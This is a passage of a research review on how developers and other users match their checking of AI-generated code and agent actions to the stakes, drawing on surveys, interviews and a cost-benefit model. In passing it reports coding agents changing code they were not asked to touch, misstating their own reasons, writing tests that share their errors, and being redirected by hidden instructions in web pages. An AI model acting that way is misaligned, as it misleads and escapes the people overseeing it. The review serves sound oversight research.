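# How people match their checking of AI output to what is at stake

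## The rule of thumb and what it would take to follow it

Generative AI systems write text and code that is often right but sometimes wrong, so users have to decide how much of it to check. Many users describe the same rule of thumb, which is to accept the output freely when the work is throwaway and read it closely when a mistake would matter. Programmers have stated this rule most often, since a program can run without anyone having read it.

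The best-known version comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI and later directed AI at Tesla. In a February 2025 post on X, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by talking to an AI and forgetting "that the code even exists". He wrote that he always pressed "Accept All", no longer read the diffs (which show the lines the AI changed) and pasted error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed them. The code grew beyond what he could easily follow. He called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

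Karpathy supplied the other half of the rule a few months later, in a post that Grady (2025) reproduced in *Coding with LLMs*. For code that he "actually and professionally" cared about, Karpathy asked the AI for several approaches before any code, made one small change at a time, looked up the documentation of unfamiliar functions and tested the result before saving it. He wanted to be "slow, defensive, careful, paranoid". By early 2026 he had moved much of his work to coding agents, AI systems that write code, run commands and edit files to finish a task. *Claude Code #4* quotes a passage in which he still advised watching them "like a hawk" on any code that mattered. That February, in a retrospective that gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reposted, he proposed calling the professional version "agentic engineering", with "more oversight and scrutiny" than vibe coding.

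Other programmers differ slightly on which code can go unreviewed. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, excuses prototypes, hackathon demos and personal scripts from review but expects professionals to review every diff. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, would leave code unread only if its users are its author or close collaborators "who understand and accept the risks". Fowler also worries about software with access to sensitive information. This matters even for weekend projects, which can hold other people's data.

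People outside programming reason similarly. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75 percent said they check at least sometimes. Some said they skip it for unimportant tasks, and one described following up the AI's links when using the information for "a consequential task". These habits are self-reported, not observed.

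### The terms

*Stakes* are how much harm follows if the output is wrong, and to whom. A wrong total that wastes its author's evening in a private budget would cost a customer money on an invoice. A *tier* is a class of uses that a person gives the same amount of checking, usually without writing the rule down. The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has at least two tiers. Willison reported that it reviews critical changes by hand and increasingly leaves the "outer layers" of the product to automated review.

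*Trust* is the attitude that a system will do what is wanted, and researchers measure it by asking people. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output, and researchers measure it by observing what people do. An accountant trusts an AI if she expects it to get a tax calculation right, and relies on it if she files its figure, whatever she thinks of it. In Lee and See's standard account, *Trust in automation*, trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. But people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, so a person can distrust an AI and use its answer anyway. Surveys of trust are therefore weak evidence about how people check AI output.

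*Overreliance* is accepting output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole, sometimes despite knowing enough to act differently. The opposite failure, *underreliance*, is rejecting output that is right, as when the programmer discards a correct function and rewrites it by hand.

*Calibrated reliance* is accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, an analyst keeps the eight correct figures in a draft and replaces the two wrong ones. This is a stricter standard than calibrated trust, which *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and performance. Someone can know that an AI is right 95 percent of the time without knowing which answers are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis,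 2026) raises a related problem for researchers. A person who agrees with everything a very accurate system suggests will perform well without showing any ability to tell good advice from bad.

*Drift* happens when checking falls behind the stakes without anyone deciding that it should. A developer writes a script for herself, colleagues start using it to bill customers, and nobody goes back to read the code. The script is now in *production*, which means it serves real users or holds real data. Willison (2025) warned in *Will the future of software development run on vibes?* that good prototypes often come under pressure to be put into production. Drift can also happen when the stakes stay the same but checking declines. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked results at first and grew "more trusting" with use. Whether that was drift depends on how good the AI was and what the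 person used it for, and the respondent mentioned neither.

### When a check pays

In the simplest model, a check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output contains a serious error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the check. The left side is what the check saves on average.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI has written a script that adds up sales figures. A review costs $50 of the developer's time (c = $50) and would catch a serious error 60 percent of the time (d = 0.6).

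| Use of the script | p | L | Average saving from a check | Worth $50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private use by the developer | 0.05 | $200 | $6 | No |
| Serving customers | 0.05 | $100,000 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Serving customers, written by a better AI model | 0.0005 | $100,000 | $30 | No |

Reviewing a private script can become worthwhile when the script starts serving customers, even if its code hasn't changed. With p at 0.05, the review is worth its cost once the possible loss passes about $1,700, which can happen the day a colleague borrows the script. With the better model, the threshold rises to about $167,000. So a developer who reads less code than a year ago may be acting sensibly rather than carelessly.

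A lot depends on whose losses L includes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a mathematical treatment of checking AI drafts, notes that someone other than the worker often bears the loss when an error gets through. If the developer counts only her own lost afternoon, L stays at $200 even after the customers arrive, so she skips the review, which is correct by her own calculation.

The inequality covers only whether to check, but in Lijo's model the worker also chooses how long to search. If the draft contains a defect, the chance that it is still unfound falls exponentially with search time. In Lijo's example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but 600 minutes to fix if it is missed. Applied one minute at a time, the same inequality shows that the first minute of searching is worth spending only if the AI's error rate exceeds 5 / (600 − 10), or about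 0.85 percent.

Under the formula, a worker who checks for the ideal length of time stops when the chance of an undiscovered defect falls to 0.85 percent, however error-prone the AI was. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but doesn't reduce defects in the finished product until its error rate falls below that threshold, at which point checking stops altogether. The formula also implies that checking time should increase much less than proportionally with the stakes. If a missed defect costs ten times as much, the ideal check is about twelve minutes longer.

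All this assumes that the worker knows the error rate. In the same example, a worker who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall after the extra defects are dealt with. (The loss applies where the true error rate is more than ten times the threshold.) A worker who overestimates it tenfold loses about 7 minutes. The true rate is also hard to learn. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 0.85 percent, the worker would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors in any of them. Lijo tested part of the model, but on AI reviewers, and people may behave differently. When the reviewers' instructions understated the error rate tenfold, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they had the true rate, and they passed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none.

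A model of checking can also leave out stakes. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when a person should confirm an agent's work on a task with many steps. Confirming every step is tedious, but waiting until the end lets an early mistake ruin everything after it. Their schedule of intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54 percent in a study with 48 people. But the only loss included in their model is time, so a grocery order and an expense claim with the same error rates and step times would get the same checks, even if a mistake in the expense claim did far more damage.

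### Stakes, reliability and ease of checking

People who say they check "important" work may be thinking of the stakes, how reliable the AI is on the task, or how easily a person can check the output. These vary separately, and they enter the inequality in different places. The stakes are L, reliability sets p, and ease of checking sets d and c.

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services. Accuracy was perfect for copying fixed fields out of fund documents and 0.799 for reconciling an account balance with a list of transactions. It was also high, at 0.983, for screening names against a reference list, but errors in that task can have very different consequences. A missed match is a regulatory incident, while a false match only makes extra work.

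The study also found that a reviewer can have less to check even when the AI is no more accurate. With a plain tool, a reviewer had to inspect all of the output because nothing indicated where the errors might be. When Ahuja required the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share needing inspection fell to 49 percent, with a target of at most 1 percent of items left wrong. The target was met in 17 of 20 configurations. Accuracy slipped slightly, from 0.962 to 0.948.

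Commentators on Karpathy have mixed up reliability and stakes. In October 2025 he said he had written Nanochat, a small ChatGPT-like system, almost entirely by hand. Quartz concluded that he didn't trust vibe coding enough to use it on his own project, and Tangermann, in *Inventor of Vibe Coding Admits He Hand-Coded His New Project*, read the episode the same way. Karpathy himself said he had tried coding agents and they "just didn't work well enough at all", possibly because the code was too different from their training data. His explanation concerns the agents' reliability, not how much harm a faulty Nanochat would do.

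Reliability also changes quickly. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports that Karpathy dates a turning point in coding agents to December 2025, before which they often made mistakes and needed close supervision. In the passage quoted in *Claude Code #4*, Karpathy also observed that the mistakes had changed from simple syntax errors to subtle conceptual ones. If that is right, p has fallen, but so has d, at least for someone who checks by skimming. Subtle errors are also a problem for the 11 percent of respondents who told Kelley and colleagues that they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, since they would have no reason to check a plausible error.

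The simple model works poorly when d is low. If a check would almost never find the error, it isn't worth doing under the inequality, but skipping it leaves the output just as dangerous. When the stakes are high, the sensible response is to find a better check, such as an automated test or a reviewer who knows the subject, or to avoid using the output for anything serious.

### What the evidence has to answer

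The first question is whether people check more when the stakes are higher. A good test would change the consequences of an error and keep the task the same. Comparing important projects with unimportant ones can't settle the question, because important work is often also harder for the AI.

The next question is whether the extra effort catches errors, since a nervous reviewer may just change more of the text, including parts that were right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies *signal detection theory* to the checking of AI output. In this theory, how well a reviewer can tell wrong statements from right ones is separate from how much evidence the reviewer wants before correcting something. Higher stakes are a reason to act on weaker evidence, but they don't make anyone better at spotting mistakes. A study therefore needs to count both the errors people fix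 and the correct statements they spoil.

The last question is whether people reconsider how much checking a piece of work needs when its use changes. Someone could follow the rule on the day a script is written and never apply it again, even after customers start using it. To find out, researchers have to follow the same piece of work over time and see whether anyone goes back to check it.

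## What engineers at Anthropic and Microsoft say they check

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 study of how the company's technical staff worked with its AI model, Claude. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. Respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work on average, so they had plenty of experience with it. They also worked for the company that sells Claude and didn't answer anonymously, which may have made their answers more favourable. About half had responded to a general invitation on the company's chat channels, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to do so.

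### Why they hand work to Claude

Interviewees gave several reasons for delegating a task, including low stakes. One engineer sent throwaway debugging and research code "straight to Claude". Others chose tasks whose results were easy to check compared with the effort of producing them, or components that were fairly separate from the rest of a project. Some delegated whatever bored them, and respondents estimated that 44 percent of their Claude-assisted work was tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. Engineers also delegated work they knew little about, as long as it looked simple. Some considered only whether prompting would be quicker than doing the job themselves, and one rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes.

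Most of these reasons have little to do with how much harm an error would cause. In the inequality from the previous section, a result that is easy to verify has a low c and a high d. A self-contained component limits how far a mistake can spread, which lowers L, but it is probably also easier for the AI to get right, which lowers p. Boredom isn't in the inequality, though a boring task may also be tedious to check. Even the engineer who delegated throwaway code contrasted it with "conceptually difficult" work and didn't mention work where errors would be harmful.

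The reasons can also conflict. Suppose an engineer has to update the access rules on fifty storage folders. The job is dull and simple, so she has two reasons to give it to Claude, but one wrong rule could expose customers' data. If she knows little about access rules, she has a third reason to delegate but is less able to check the result.

Anthropic found that its engineers differed on whether to use Claude for subjects they didn't know well. One didn't know Linux or Git (a system for tracking versions of code) very well and was glad that Claude made up for it. Others kept to familiar subjects so that they could verify what Claude produced. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

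Delegating and checking are separate decisions, however. An engineer can hand over an entire task and then read every line of the result. The interviews contain more about what people gave Claude than about how closely they read its output.

### How much they hand over

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work. They said they usually worked back and forth with Claude and validated its output, particularly when the task was complex or the stakes were high. This seems consistent with the rule of thumb, but the percentage is hard to interpret because, as Anthropic acknowledged, some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no verification at all, and others to mean light oversight. Under the first definition, a respondent who skimmed all of Claude's output could truthfully answer zero.

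Respondents estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done otherwise, including nice-to-have data dashboards and exploratory projects that weren't worth an engineer's time. If much of this extra work is unimportant, average checking per task could fall even if everyone checked important work as carefully as before.

Many interviewees said they had started with simple tasks and gradually delegated harder ones. One compared this to learning to rely on Google Maps. The engineer first used the app only for unknown routes, and similarly asked Claude for code in SQL, an unfamiliar database language, but not in Python, which the engineer knew. The engineer then used the app for routes that were familiar except for the last mile, and eventually even for the daily commute, taking any detour it suggested and trusting that it had compared all the options. The engineer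 now used Claude Code in a similar way.

In this account, the engineer trusts the map as much for a drive to the airport as for a drive to the shops. The engineer's confidence grew with experience, which is reasonable up to a point, because fewer checks are worthwhile when p is lower. But a long run of apparently good results is weaker evidence about a coding agent than about a map, because a driver usually discovers a bad route within the hour, while a security hole in code can go unnoticed for years.

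The session transcripts show the same growth in delegation. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 per session to 21.2. The average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks had become more complex. Interviewees said they kept high-level design for themselves, though many described the boundary as a "moving target", and design and planning grew from 1 percent of Claude Code use to about 10 percent. These figures don't measure how much code people read, so an engineer who lets Claude take 20 steps and then studies the result would look the same in the data as one who accepts it unread.

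Some staff worried that they would become worse at checking. Supervising Claude takes coding skills that may fade when Claude does the coding, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". If those skills fade, d falls while the stakes stay the same. One engineer cared more about being able to use AI safely for important tasks than about doing them unaided. Another occasionally worked without Claude to keep their skills up. Others were unconcerned, including one who was still confident that they could write critical code well.

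### Serious code and demos

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked more directly about checking. They interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the interviewees, partly because developers at other firms were reluctant to discuss proprietary work. Most of the 17 used agents daily, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years.

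One developer said of serious software, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." His code was part of a larger system, and in meetings his colleagues made decisions that depended on him knowing exactly how it worked. Another developer often built prototypes just to demonstrate an idea. She didn't much care how that code was designed and was happy to let the agent "just run wild".

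Both statements fit the rule of thumb, but stakes aren't the only difference between the two kinds of work. The interviewees reviewed most rigorously when an agent was adding to an existing codebase, where old modules depend on one another in ways the agent may not account for, while a new prototype has few such dependencies. A careful developer would therefore read more of the code added to an existing codebase, even if an error in either would do the same harm. The two statements also come from different people, and neither person described moving a piece of work from one tier to the other.

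The developer who built demos once wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, to code that an agent had written. It took her "quite a bit of time" to understand the code, because she hadn't written it. If a tiny edit is that slow, reviewing a whole prototype before launch will take a lot of time, and c will be high just when L has risen.

Developers also adjusted to the stakes before the agent wrote anything. On production software, they usually gave it small, well-defined tasks that it could finish in a minute or less. On prototype work, one developer let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes. Developers rarely watched the agent work, but many agreed on a plan with it first, and some kept lists of things it must never delete. A measure of how much code people read would not capture these precautions.

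### Four shortcuts

The interviewees talked most about reviewing code after the agent had finished, which they found hard. Agents produce a lot of code, and when a developer asks for a fix, the agent may also change other parts, so the developer has to review everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that people used to cope.

Some developers checked the agent's plan and, if it was sound, assumed that the agent had followed it. One looked at the plan and the final result and ignored the steps in between. But another said that agents sometimes "go on a tangent", and a third estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 percent of the time, while sounding very confident. Suppose the plan for a billing site includes a check that customers are allowed to see an invoice. The agent might write code that checks only whether the customer has logged in, which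 would let customers read each other's invoices. A developer who reviewed only the plan would miss the mistake.

Other developers relied on tests. One had the agent run tests they had agreed on, because reading the results was easier than going through the code. Another thought that with good enough tests he could treat the code as "a complete black box", but only if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them, and the specification captured exactly what the product's designers wanted. Without those conditions, an agent may write both the code and the tests, and the same misunderstanding can end up in both. On the billing site, a test in which a customer logs in and opens her own invoice would pass. A good set of tests may well catch more failures than a tired reader would, but only failures that someone thought to test for.

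Skimming was a main way of coping with the volume. Before submitting code, one developer looked over the name and inputs of each function and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. He also compared the agent's work with its explanations and closing summary. A skim can reveal a missing file or a pointless function, but it is much less likely to reveal the subtle conceptual errors that Karpathy described. Comparing the code with the agent's summary can also miss errors, because if the agent misunderstood the task, both may reflect the same misunderstanding.

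Developers also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One usually had to accept its choices when it used an unfamiliar software library. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line, "and they looked legit". He and the man who approves every line of serious code could both truthfully say in a survey that they review every line, though he would probably miss more errors. An engineering manager gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement helps only if the agents make different mistakes, and models trained on similar material may make the same ones.

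Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does, though one of the two researchers who analysed the interviews at first saw them as risky. Their view seems right for demos. For important work, each shortcut lowers c but worsens d, and a developer who takes one will still believe and say that the code was reviewed. The study doesn't establish how often people abandon the shortcuts when the stakes rise. At least two of the examples, the skimmed functions and the Go feature, involved code that developers were submitting or had already released.

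### What developers did on camera

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 professional developers use agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers had chosen, between August and October 2025. Nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three didn't necessarily read the code, but monitored the agent's decisions and tried out the program. The other developer wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations.

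The results look different depending on whether one sorts the 12 who used agent-written code by the kind of software or by how well they knew the subject:

| Work | Reviewed every change | Didn't necessarily read the code |
|---|---|---|
| Production software, familiar subject | 5 | 0 |
| Other work, familiar subject | 4 | 0 |
| Other work, unfamiliar subject | 0 | 3 |

Everyone working on production software reviewed everything, as the rule of thumb predicts, but so did a developer making a card game. One of the three who didn't review everything was building a login system, where a mistake could let strangers into other people's accounts. That developer still reviewed the plan, refused some software packages the agent tried to install and tested the system through its interface.

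Familiarity therefore predicted close reading better than stakes did. The sample is tiny, nobody was doing unfamiliar production work, and Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether one of the nine was doing familiar work. The researchers' presence may also have made everyone more careful. Still, the pattern fits the interviews at Microsoft, where developers trusted agents most on subjects they couldn't judge.

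Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers, mostly AI enthusiasts, about which tasks suit agents. All eight who mentioned high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work considered it unsuitable, and all twelve who mentioned prototypes and small projects considered them suitable. Some developers thus protect themselves when stakes are high by not using an agent at all, instead of by checking its output.

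*Good Vibrations?* (2025) found that vibe coders also say they adjust their trust to the project and its level of risk, and that many vibe code weekend projects or tools for their own use. *Vibe coding: programming through conversation with artificial intelligence* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) examined what people do while vibe coding, using more than eight hours of video in which four programmers thought aloud as they worked.

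One of the four was building a chat application that he hoped to turn into a public product. He said he liked reviewing changes because it helped him "remain in control to some extent". But he once accepted a large number of changes within two seconds, and another time he skipped a test, saying "let's just wing it". Sarkar and Drosos call this style of reading "impressionistic scanning". The programmer glances at the size and shape of a change, looks for expected function names, and reads closely only where something catches his eye.

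Sarkar and Drosos see this as skillful, and the same programmer often rejected code that called functions that didn't exist. They concluded that the four mostly avoided trusting the AI too much. But they didn't count the errors that got through, so it isn't clear whether two seconds was enough. The programmers were also performing for an audience, which may have encouraged them to hurry. One, who was adding features to a live gaming website, said she would review even simple changes before releasing them. A viewer objected that "code review is not vibe coding".

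People can badly misjudge their own work with AI. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which 75 percent of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. They also estimated that AI had made them 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower, so their reports of how much they read could be just as far off.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that 16 percent of the company's pull requests (proposed code changes that others can review before they go in) received substantive review comments before it introduced an AI reviewer, and 54 percent did afterward. Anthropic published these numbers to launch the reviewer as a product, and colleagues may have read pull requests without commenting on them. But its engineers marked less than 1 percent of the AI's findings as incorrect, so human reviewers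 had probably been missing many problems.

In one case the AI reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have broken a production service's authentication. The change looked routine, and Anthropic says this kind normally gets a quick approval. The engineer admitted they wouldn't have caught the problem. People can match their checking to the stakes only if they recognise them, and a small change can look less important than it is.

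### After the summer of 2025

Anthropic's staff were describing work with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since surpassed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and an automated reviewer read proposed changes before they were added. Anthropic estimated from past records that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

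The Claude Code team has moved furthest from line-by-line reading. Claude now writes about 90 percent of the product, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. The developer who approved every line in 2025 called it "extremely problematic" not to know exactly what each line of serious software does. The team's stated aim is to spend as little human time on review as it can without causing more incidents or having to undo more changes (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026).

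Reading all of an AI's output has also become less practical outside engineering. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

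## Developer surveys on project type and checking

Interviews with a few dozen engineers can't establish how common their habits are. Surveys reach far more developers but still rely on self-reports.

For Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 1,149 people answered questions online in October 2025. Most were software engineers, and all had used AI at work in the past year. Sonar asked which types of work involved AI, and fewer people named the more important kinds of software:

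| Type of work | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Prototypes, experiments and proofs of concept | 88% |
| Production software for internal, non-critical use | 83% |
| Production software for customers | 73% |
| Production software for business-critical or mission-critical services | 58% |

The decline looks like developers following the rule of thumb, but the question began "Thinking about your team / company", so a developer whose colleagues used AI on the payment system could tick the last box without having worked on it. The percentages are also of all 1,149 respondents, apparently including people whose companies make no business-critical software, so part of the drop may just mean that fewer companies make it. Respondents could also tick a box for any amount of AI help, from one suggested line to an entire service.

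Sonar separately asked respondents how much they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" (committing means saving a change to the project's permanent record). The report's headline figure of 48 percent who always check counts only those who completely agreed. Someone who agreed "somewhat" may check nearly everything. Similarly, the 96 percent who don't "fully trust" AI code are all those who didn't completely agree that it is functionally correct, so a developer who thinks it is right 99 times out of 100 could be among them.

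Sonar treats the gap between 96 percent and 48 percent as a failure to verify, but the 52 percent who did not agree with "I always check" could include disciplined developers as well as careless ones. A developer who followed the rule of thumb perfectly could not agree with that statement, because she would leave her throwaway code unread.

A breakdown of checking by type of project would help to separate them, but the report doesn't include one. It compares developers by experience, company size and use of Sonar's own product. The survey therefore shows where companies use AI but doesn't show how carefully developers check its output on each type of project.

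The published figures of 58 percent and 52 percent add up to 110 percent, so at least 10 percent of respondents must both belong to a team or company that uses AI on business-critical software and not have completely agreed that they always check. For customer-facing software, the minimum is 25 percent. The real overlaps are probably larger, though these respondents may not write the critical code themselves.

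The report's figures on agents, which come from 737 respondents, may also reflect stakes. Respondents' teams used agents most for documentation (68 percent) and least for fixing security vulnerabilities (28 percent) and setting up or managing infrastructure (29 percent), where a mistake can do a lot of damage. Reliability explains some of this, since users rated agents most effective at documentation. But they rated agents about equally effective at infrastructure work and code review, and nearly twice as many teams used them for code review. Teams may have avoided using agents for infrastructure because of the stakes, or fewer teams may have infrastructure work to give them.

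Sonar sells SonarQube, a tool that checks code automatically, and its report has a chapter promoting the tool as "the essential verification layer for AI code". The company benefits if readers conclude that developers don't check enough, which is a good reason to rely on the wording of the survey questions rather than on the report's headlines.

### The rules developers state

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) comes closer to asking about stakes. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 14,304 people chose one of six answers about when they trust AI output at work:

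| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

About a third of respondents chose an answer that limits trust to less important or less risky work. Nearly half chose one based on ease of checking. Stack Overflow describes this larger group as trusting AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", but the answer they chose doesn't mention risk. Respondents could give only one answer, so some who chose ease of checking may also consider the stakes. And the question is about trust, which is weak evidence of what people check.

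In the same survey, 67 percent of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Stack Overflow concludes that once code reaches a production server, AI "gets shown the door". But the 20 percent figure is about running the servers, a job many developers never do, and AI-written code can still end up on them. The respondents are also not a random sample because, as Our World in Data points out, frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

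Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals about agents in April 2026. Sixty percent blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. These are sensible precautions, but the protection from requiring approval depends on how closely someone reads each request.

### Reviewing code and approving actions

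Coding agents can do damage that doesn't appear in the code they write. An agent might run a command that deletes data, or read a file of passwords, and still produce a program that looks fine. So agents often stop to show an *approval prompt*, a request for permission to take an action.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, asking the same people how they review code and how they respond to these requests. They recruited 124 through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Half of the respondents used agents every day.

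The respondents described tiers much like those in the rule of thumb. Sixty-five percent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Half said they required additional human review for high-risk changes, and 63 percent required approval or warnings before risky actions.

Wu and colleagues then asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 percent, and highest for using the internet or outside services, at 36 percent. This order partly fits the rule of thumb, although internet access is also risky because a web page can contain hidden instructions that redirect the agent.

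The 64 percent figure may be less worrying than it sounds, because it includes developers who habitually let an agent look up documentation online but study every other request. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar or low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable, and they treat the answers as reports of a habit, not of mistakes.

About half the respondents, 105 people, said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. Of these, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other respondents. In a sample this size, that difference could easily be due to chance.

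Suppose an agent writes a script that reorganises a customer database. While testing it, the agent asks to run it on the live database, and the developer, busy answering an email, clicks "approve". She later reads every line of the script before adding it to the project and finds it sound, but by then it has already changed the customers' records.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review: reading sensitive files, accessing personal or proprietary data, changing production settings, and running destructive commands. All four can do serious harm, so these developers may have been matching their checking to the stakes. However, Wu and colleagues tested 76 combinations of reviewing habits and actions and found a reliable link in only six. In one of those six, developers who consulted documentation when reviewing code were more likely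 to approve the reading of sensitive files without close review.

In the survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy generally approved more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. There was no sign that they saved their attention for the few dangerous requests, which would be a sensible way to give an agent a lot of freedom. The link between autonomy and approval without close review was most consistent for autonomy in planning, architecture, and security and compliance work, where it held for all seven types of action. The link was not significant for autonomy in documentation or research.

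### People who work on safety-critical systems

Sixty-five respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than the other respondents did, for six of the seven types of action. At face value, this contradicts the rule of thumb, but Wu and colleagues don't report how large the difference was, and it has several possible explanations other than carelessness about serious work.

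People in critical jobs may simply use agents more. Heavy users see more approval prompts, so they have more chances to approve one without reading it. Wu and colleagues considered this possibility for a related finding about people who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents, or of concerning practices such as leaving passwords in AI-written code.

They reported that finding as an *odds ratio*. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. Of the 147 respondents who knew of an incident or concerning practice, 103 often approved some type of action without close review and 44 didn't, so the odds were about 2.3. Of the 46 who knew of none, 20 did and 26 didn't, so the odds were about 0.8. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 3. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

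Wu and colleagues give the ratio as 3.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 1.46 to 6.38. The shares were 70 percent and 43 percent, so the informed group was about 1.6 times as likely to approve actions this way, not three times as likely.

When Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for where they were recruited, the odds ratio fell only to 2.76. Heavy use therefore explains little of the link with awareness. But the causation could be reversed, because someone who approves requests carelessly is more likely to cause an incident, and so to know of one.

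Wu and colleagues report no such adjustment for the safety-critical group. Heavy use may explain just as little there, but the published results don't show whether it does.

A more basic problem is that the survey asked about people's approval habits in general, not on safety-critical work in particular. Respondents could list several kinds of project. An engineer who writes software for infusion pumps and also runs a hobby website might approve everything on the website and study every request at work. She would count as a safety-critical developer who often approves actions without close review, even though she matches her checking to the stakes.

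The safety-critical group may also be less specialised than it sounds. Nearly as many respondents reported safety-critical work (32 percent) as work on production systems (38 percent). "Operational harm" is a broad category, and some people may have had an ordinary outage in mind. Others may tick many boxes in any survey, which would make them look careless and make their work look safety-critical. Wu and colleagues raise this last problem. Their incident result still held when they left out 12 people who had given the same answer for all seven types of action, but they don't describe a similar check for the safety-critical group.

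Selection could also produce the result, because everyone in the survey used coding agents. Huang and colleagues' survey suggested that some developers keep agents away from high-stakes work altogether. If the most cautious safety-critical developers avoid agents, a survey of agent users will include mostly their less cautious colleagues. Safety-critical developers as a group could then be very careful even if those who use agents are not.

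The number of permission prompts also matters. A company that makes medical devices might set its agents to ask permission for everything, while a startup might let its agents run common commands freely. The medical developers would then face many more requests, most of them trivial, and might approve more of them at a glance. If this explanation is right, the extra checks the company requires because of the higher stakes lead its developers to read each request less carefully. Wu and colleagues asked whether people restricted their agents or required approval, but not which actions people had approved in advance.

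"Often" and "close review" mean different things to different people. Safety-critical developers may have stricter standards and call a review cursory that other developers would call close. Only a record of what developers read before accepting AI output could rule this out.

Sample quality is also a concern, although Wu and colleagues screened responses strictly. They rejected about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, including 251 completed too quickly and five from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. One rejected submission contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The chance to earn six dollars may have attracted people who weren't developers. The main results were in the same direction among recruits from social media and from Prolific, which is reassuring, but the screening may have removed some honest people who read quickly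 and missed some fake responses.

The result counts against the assumption that people who work on dangerous systems carry their careful habits over to their use of agents. But it has too many possible explanations to be good evidence that high stakes make developers careless.

### Differences between developers and between activities

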